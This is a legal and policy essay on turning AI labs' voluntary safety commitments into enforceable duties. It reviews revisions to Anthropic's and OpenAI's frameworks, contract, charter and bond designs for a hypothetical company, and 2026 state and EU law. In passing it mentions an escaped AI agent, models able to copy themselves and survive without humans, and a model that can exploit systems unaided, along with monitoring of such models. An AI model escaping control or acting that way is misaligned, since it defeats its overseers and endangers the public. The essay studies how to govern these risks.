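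The most obvious objection to letting more people sue is that the lawsuits would burden companies, as they did in California. Until 2004, even people who had lost nothing could sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta is using now. One firm, the Trevor Law Group, demanded settlements from thousands of small businesses, many of them car repair shops, over trivial violations. Voters then limited private suits to people who had lost money or property. AI companies can afford better lawyers than repair shops can, but many weak cases would still distract their safety staff. Competitors might sue too; the person who spent the most to enforce OpenAI's mission, for example, owned a rival company.

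Attorneys general lack the resources to bring enough cases. A 2016 survey by Cindy Lott and colleagues, *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, found only about 355 full-time staff overseeing charities across the states. Delaware hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to review OpenAI's restructuring. California's agreement requires the OpenAI Foundation to pay for experts to review a change of control, but not to investigate an escaped AI agent.

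Stronger state oversight seems to help. In *Constraining Managers without Owners* (2015), Mihir Desai and Robert Yetman found that nonprofits in states with stronger rules for detecting misconduct spent more on charity and paid insiders less. This is a correlation, and it comes mostly from ordinary nonprofits, whose spending is much easier to judge than an AI company's safety.

A second objection is that private groups would sue for political reasons or to attract donations. Some would, but elected attorneys general have political reasons too. The one who stopped the sale of Hershey in 2002 was running for governor. When Bonta approved OpenAI's restructuring, he listed among his achievements "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The agreement mentions the thousands of jobs OpenAI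 provides in the state. It is reasonable for a state to want jobs, but they give its attorney general a reason to go easy on a company that could move them elsewhere.

Critics also say that members of the public don't know enough about AI to decide which tests are adequate. Most state lawyers don't either, and California's case depends heavily on what OpenAI and outside evaluators have already published. A private group could sometimes do better. For example, Not For Private Gain noticed details of OpenAI's safety framework that few generalist prosecutors would look for. Whether the state or a private group sues, a judge could appoint a technical expert to advise the court.

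These objections justify limiting public suits more than banning them. A state could let established nonprofits ask for court orders but not damages, which would remove the money that attracted the Trevor Law Group. A nonprofit would first have to persuade a judge that its case was serious and notify the attorney general, who could take the case over. The judge would also need the power to shorten the notice period when a release is imminent.

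Public suits would still work only where outsiders can see the facts. The Clean Water Act makes this easy because many polluters have to publish their own measurements. California could start with a commitment that is just as easy to check and doesn't require a judge to understand AI, such as OpenAI's commitment to publish an annual report on its mission. If OpenAI fails to publish the report, Bonta could authorize an outside group to sue for it.

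## Turning a safety promise into an enforceable duty

Halden's promise of eight weeks of outside testing appears only on its website. No outsider signed it, and Halden can change it without anyone's consent. Most safety commitments at real AI companies take the same form. The company publishes a policy on what it will do as its models become more dangerous and keeps the right to rewrite that policy.

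### How Anthropic has rewritten its policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out numbered AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the key commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models advanced faster than the safeguards.

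| Version | Main changes | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of three; more flexible tests; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mostly looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | More thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security no longer has to withstand sophisticated insiders | Looser |
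| 3.0, February 2026 | No more promise to pause regardless of what rivals do; regular risk reports and published safety goals | Looser on action, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A narrower threshold for AI research; fewer employees see unredacted risk reports; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Mixed |

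Several requirements became looser just as they started to matter. In its public log of the revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the policy's first year it finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The next version doubled the interval to six months because, Anthropic argued, rushed tests are worse. Version 2.2 narrowed a security standard eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic explained that the dangers in question didn't depend much on a few employees stealing a model. Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic could make the changes without anyone outside the company accepting them.

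Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update so far to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026), which still calls the policy voluntary, now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It reasons that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

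Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, an outside body with no vote on the changes. The February rewrite of the policy took effect about two months before the trust's appointees became a majority of the board.

The trust does have one veto under the policy. Anthropic sometimes justifies going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risks that rivals' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the policy officer decide. This right is valuable, but the board could delete it after only consulting the trustees, and Variant argues that a policy the company can rewrite doesn't give the trust a veto.

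In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Its 2024 policy barred training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, so this determination could have forced the company to stop. Under the current policy, it plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research and publish its progress. It must delay a model this capable only in limited cases, such as when it has a clear lead or all its closest rivals have strong safeguards. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found no announcement of the determination apart from the share filing. Version 3.4 of the policy was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

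### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's equivalent dates from December 2023. Under the first version, the company could release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was "medium" or lower. A new version in April 2025 dropped persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracks and added an escape clause, under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival.

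OpenAI's managers make these decisions with advice from an internal safety group, and the company's board can reverse their decisions. The public has no formal way to object.

The framework came under strain in summer 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes two causes: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. It also began monitoring its most capable models, which required roughly 20% extra computing.

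On September 1, OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, meaning the model, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing this kind of training. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make that a rule.

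These precautions were expensive, so they are evidence that a company can tighten its practices without being forced to. But OpenAI tightened its practices after an attack, and it can relax them again. Who carries out the framework is also in dispute. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

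### What makes a promise enforceable

An enforceable promise needs a precise trigger. A court can tell whether a company released a model before a certain date, but not whether the company was "responsible." Many public benefit corporations choose purposes so vague that nobody could prove they had failed to meet them. Variant cites the egg company Vital Farms, whose stated benefits include "bringing joy to our customers."

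Someone also has to be entitled to enforce the promise. That person needs the right to stop the company, not just to hear its plans.

The remedy must arrive before the harm. For a dangerous model, that usually means an injunction, a court order forbidding the release.

Finally, the company must not be able to cancel the promise when it becomes expensive. If Halden and its investors can agree to drop the promise, it protects the public only until they both want to drop it.

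### One clause in six places

Suppose Halden is private and considers a clause that bars it from releasing a model above capability level X without an outside assessor's approval. It first has to define X. Halden could use a test in which biology novices attempt a set of laboratory planning tasks. The model is above X if novices using it succeed more than twice as often as novices using only a search engine. A named assessor runs the test and has eight weeks to decide, and silence doesn't count as approval. The clause also covers using the model to automate Halden's own research.

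If the clause is in a *published policy*, ordinary people can do almost nothing to enforce it. They can't sue for breach of contract, because they gave Halden nothing in return for the promise. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if Halden breaks the safety framework it has published under SB 53. But the board can change the framework first, and Halden then has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. Halden could delete the clause on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the deletion the following month. It would have to disclose on release day how far outside evaluators were involved, but that would be too late to stop the release.

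In an *investor contract*, the clause lets the investor sue as soon as it learns of a planned release. Damages would be close to useless because they compensate for lost money, and the investor loses none if the release is profitable, so it needs an injunction. To get one before trial, the investor must show that it will probably win, that money couldn't repair the harm, and that the order would do more good than harm. Halden can make this easier by agreeing in advance that any breach causes irreparable harm, which Delaware courts usually accept.

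Waiver is a bigger problem, because start-up financing contracts commonly let a majority of the preferred shareholders waive a term for everyone. A foundation with 5% of those shares could lose its clause if venture funds with 60% waive it to allow the launch. Section 122(18) lets Halden avoid this by making a separate contract with the foundation, but the foundation itself could still agree to a waiver.

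A *contract naming an outside beneficiary* gives the right to enforce the safety promise to someone who doesn't profit from the launch, such as a public health charity. Halden's contract would have to state this right explicitly. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), residents of East Los Angeles sued companies that had promised the federal government to hire local unemployed people. The California Supreme Court rejected the suit because the government hadn't meant to give the residents a right to enforce the contracts. Halden's contract should therefore name the charity, let it seek an injunction, require Halden to pay its legal costs and forbid any change without its consent. Without the consent requirement, Halden and the investor can generally cancel the clause until the charity accepts it, relies on it or sues.

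A *charter provision* is stronger still. Delaware law lets a charter depend on an outside person's decision, so the charter can make the assessor's approval a condition of release. Directors have no discretion to violate the charter, so the business judgment rule wouldn't protect them if they did. If the charter denies Halden the power to release without approval, any shareholder can ask a court to block an unapproved release, and Delaware's attorney general apparently can too.

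But Halden's board and a majority of the votes can amend the charter, and the founder may control both. Halden could require a larger majority, though few companies do this to protect their mission. Variant cites a 2024 study by Jens Dammann of all 19 public benefit corporations then trading in the United States. Only four required a larger majority to weaken the mission, while 13 of the other 15 required one to change other parts of the charter. The rule's wording also matters. The advertising company The Trade Desk had a two-thirds rule for charter changes, but a Delaware court let it move its incorporation to Nevada on a simple majority because the rule didn't cover such moves.

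A *trust or foundation veto* uses a special share like the one Halden's foundation held in the earlier example. The holder decides after hearing from the assessor, and in court it has to prove only that it didn't consent. The founder alone can't remove a well-drafted veto, so its protection depends on the trustees, who could approve a bad release or surrender the share.

A *statute* could require the approval whether or not Halden agrees, as US law has done for new drugs since 1962. A regulator would only have to prove that Halden released the model without approval. No investor could waive the rule, though Halden could lobby to repeal it or challenge it in court. Fan and Nguyen propose a milder law requiring AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. At Halden, the founder would choose the committee's members, so that law would achieve little without strict rules on their independence.

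| Where the clause is | Who can sue | What they must prove | Likely remedy | Who can cancel it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published policy | California's attorney general; investors who lost money | Halden broke its current policy or misled people | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or damages for investors | Halden's board |
| Investor contract | The investor | The model was above X and had no approval | Injunction, with little or no damages | Halden and the investor, or often a majority of investors |
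| Contract naming a charity | The charity | The same, and that the contract lets it sue | Injunction, plus a forfeited bond if the contract has one | Halden and the investor, with the charity's consent |
| Charter provision | Any shareholder, and apparently Delaware's attorney general | The release violated the charter | Injunction | The board and a majority of votes, unless the charter sets a higher bar |
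| Trust or foundation veto | The trust or foundation | It didn't consent | Injunction | The trust or foundation must agree |
| Statute | A regulator or attorney general | Halden released the model without approval | Injunction and fines | The legislature, or a court that strikes the law down |

For a private company, the best arrangement is probably a charter veto held by a trust, plus a contract that lets a charity sue if the trust ignores the assessor. Halden would then have to persuade two bodies, neither of which earns anything from the launch. The assessor would need to report directly to both.

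### Putting up a bond

A bond makes breaking the promise expensive even if nobody gets to court in time. Halden would deposit money with an independent agent, who would pay it to a pandemic preparedness fund if Halden released the model without approval.

In the earlier testing example, skipping the tests left Halden's owners $500 million better off. If Halden expects an 80% chance of losing the bond after a breach, the bond has to exceed $625 million, because 80% of $625 million is $500 million. If the deposit earns 4% a year and Halden could have earned 12% by investing the money in its business, a bond of that size costs Halden about $50 million a year, far less than the $4.5 billion of expected public harm that the testing prevents.

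Courts may refuse to enforce such a bond. US contract law allows a fixed payment that reasonably estimates the other side's loss, but not one meant to punish. The charity loses little if Halden releases early, so a judge might see $625 million as a penalty, even though the public's expected loss is far larger. A legislature could fix this by making an exception for such bonds, much as Delaware did for mergers in 2024 when it let companies agree on penalties for a buyer that backs out.

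Evidence on bonds from the oil industry is encouraging. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post bonds. About 6% of producers left the market almost immediately, mostly small ones with worse environmental records, and environmental outcomes improved sharply. The coal industry shows why someone other than the company has to hold the money. Several states let large mining companies guarantee their own cleanup costs with no deposit. When three of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, they had more than $2 billion of these guarantees outstanding.

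A bond works best when the company would gain less by breaking its promise than it would forfeit. If Halden's executives believe an early release will make the company worth trillions, they will willingly forfeit a $625 million bond.

### What the law now adds

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main duty | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
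| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar, with faster incident reports | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Set up safety teams and hire outside auditors | Nobody directly | None |

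SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using a very large amount of computing power. They must publish a framework explaining how they measure catastrophic risks, when they apply safeguards and how they use outside assessors. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They also must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks.

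SB 53 requires a company to keep its safety promises but lets the company choose what to promise. Halden breaks the law if its framework guarantees eight weeks of outside testing and it allows only two, but two weeks may be legal if the framework guarantees only "appropriate" testing. Companies can also put their strongest promises outside the framework. Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it is unclear how much of that policy the state could enforce under the law.

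The penalty is small too. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A violation would still bring bad publicity and could support a shareholder suit against the directors.

New York's legislature originally passed a version of the RAISE Act that was much closer to Halden's clause. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the penalties and brought the law close to California's. The final law still adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

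The European Union has the strongest powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and a panel of independent experts can formally alert the Commission to a danger. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion for a company with revenue of $67 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

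Companies that sign an EU code of practice agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They don't need the evaluators' approval to release a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI) is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will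 choose their auditors before it is settled what the auditors should check.

Voluntary programs without penalties have a poor record. After the 1984 chemical disaster in Bhopal, American chemical companies created one called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that Responsible Care's members reduced their pollution no faster than other companies, and possibly more slowly. The accord could do better if the auditors publish their findings, since a company that misrepresents them could face a deception suit.

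*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals before Congress, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to Halden's clause because it would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. That liability would make shareholders bear some of the harm to outsiders that they can currently ignore. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

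### Objections to binding promises

Precise triggers are hard to write. Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI-accelerated research in April 2026 and revised it again in July, conceding that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize." Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the July models hadn't crossed it, according to Zinner, but the answer was uncertain even after METR's review, and a judge would have had little chance of settling it.

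Halden can avoid much of this by tying the clause to an event, such as a test score, an amount of computing or the assessor's signature, instead of a concept. A simple trigger will sometimes delay a harmless model. Banks accept a similar drawback when they make loans conditional on a borrower's finances. *Large-Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis* (Ilia Dichev and Douglas Skinner, 2002) found that lenders set these conditions so tightly that borrowers breached them in about 30% of loans, often without being in serious trouble. A breach lets the lender look more closely and then decide whether to waive it.

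Waivers are more worrying at an AI company because an investor who waives the clause may profit from the risk. A trust or charity with no shares should therefore decide whether to waive it. The assessor's independence matters for the same reason. If Halden can replace an assessor who refuses approval, the next one will probably grant it.

The most serious objection is that a less careful competitor might benefit, which was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its commitment to an unconditional pause. The objection can't be dismissed, but every company in a race can use it to justify almost anything.

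One answer is a conditional commitment, in which Halden would promise to wait only while its main rivals are bound by the same clause. Anthropic's current policy includes a similar promise, but it applies only with "strong evidence" that all competitors at the frontier can make a strong argument for safety. One reckless company is therefore enough to release Anthropic from the promise, and Anthropic judges the evidence itself.

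Climate policy shows how much the wording of a condition matters. The European Union offered to cut its emissions by 30% instead of 20% by 2020 if other developed countries made comparable efforts, but it never decided that they had. The Kyoto Protocol had a numerical condition. It would take effect once at least 55 countries had ratified it, including enough developed countries to account for 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. When Russia ratified it in 2004, nobody could argue about whether the condition had been met. Halden's clause could similarly apply once three of five named rivals have signed with the same assessor.

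OpenAI has moved toward this idea. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's call for common thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. OpenAI hasn't said exactly where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it. Rivals that agree among themselves to delay products risk breaking antitrust law, so each would be safer making its promise to a government or under a statute.

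Critics also doubt that judges can decide technical disputes about AI, but under Halden's clause a judge mostly checks whether the assessor signed. The contract could send disputes about the test itself to a panel of three experts, chosen in advance, who must decide within two weeks, with the release on hold until they do. The British construction industry has used a similar process since 1998. An adjudicator normally decides within 28 days, and both sides must comply unless a court, an arbitrator or a settlement later changes the result. Halden's panel should publish its decisions, because private arbitration can hide a company's failures.

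A binding promise may turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. A year later, the company concluded that the abilities it had specified didn't require those safeguards. A contract that locked in the original policy would have forced Anthropic to spend money on the wrong danger. Strict penalties can also be too harsh for trivial mistakes, such as forfeiting $625 million for finishing an evaluation three days late.

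A short period to correct minor breaches would deal with the second problem. For the first, Halden could be allowed to tighten the clause immediately but to loosen it only with the charity's consent and after 90 days' public notice. Under that rule, Anthropic would have needed an outsider's consent and 90 days' notice to narrow its security standard, which it did eight days before releasing the first model the standard covered. A company with a good argument should usually be able to get that consent.
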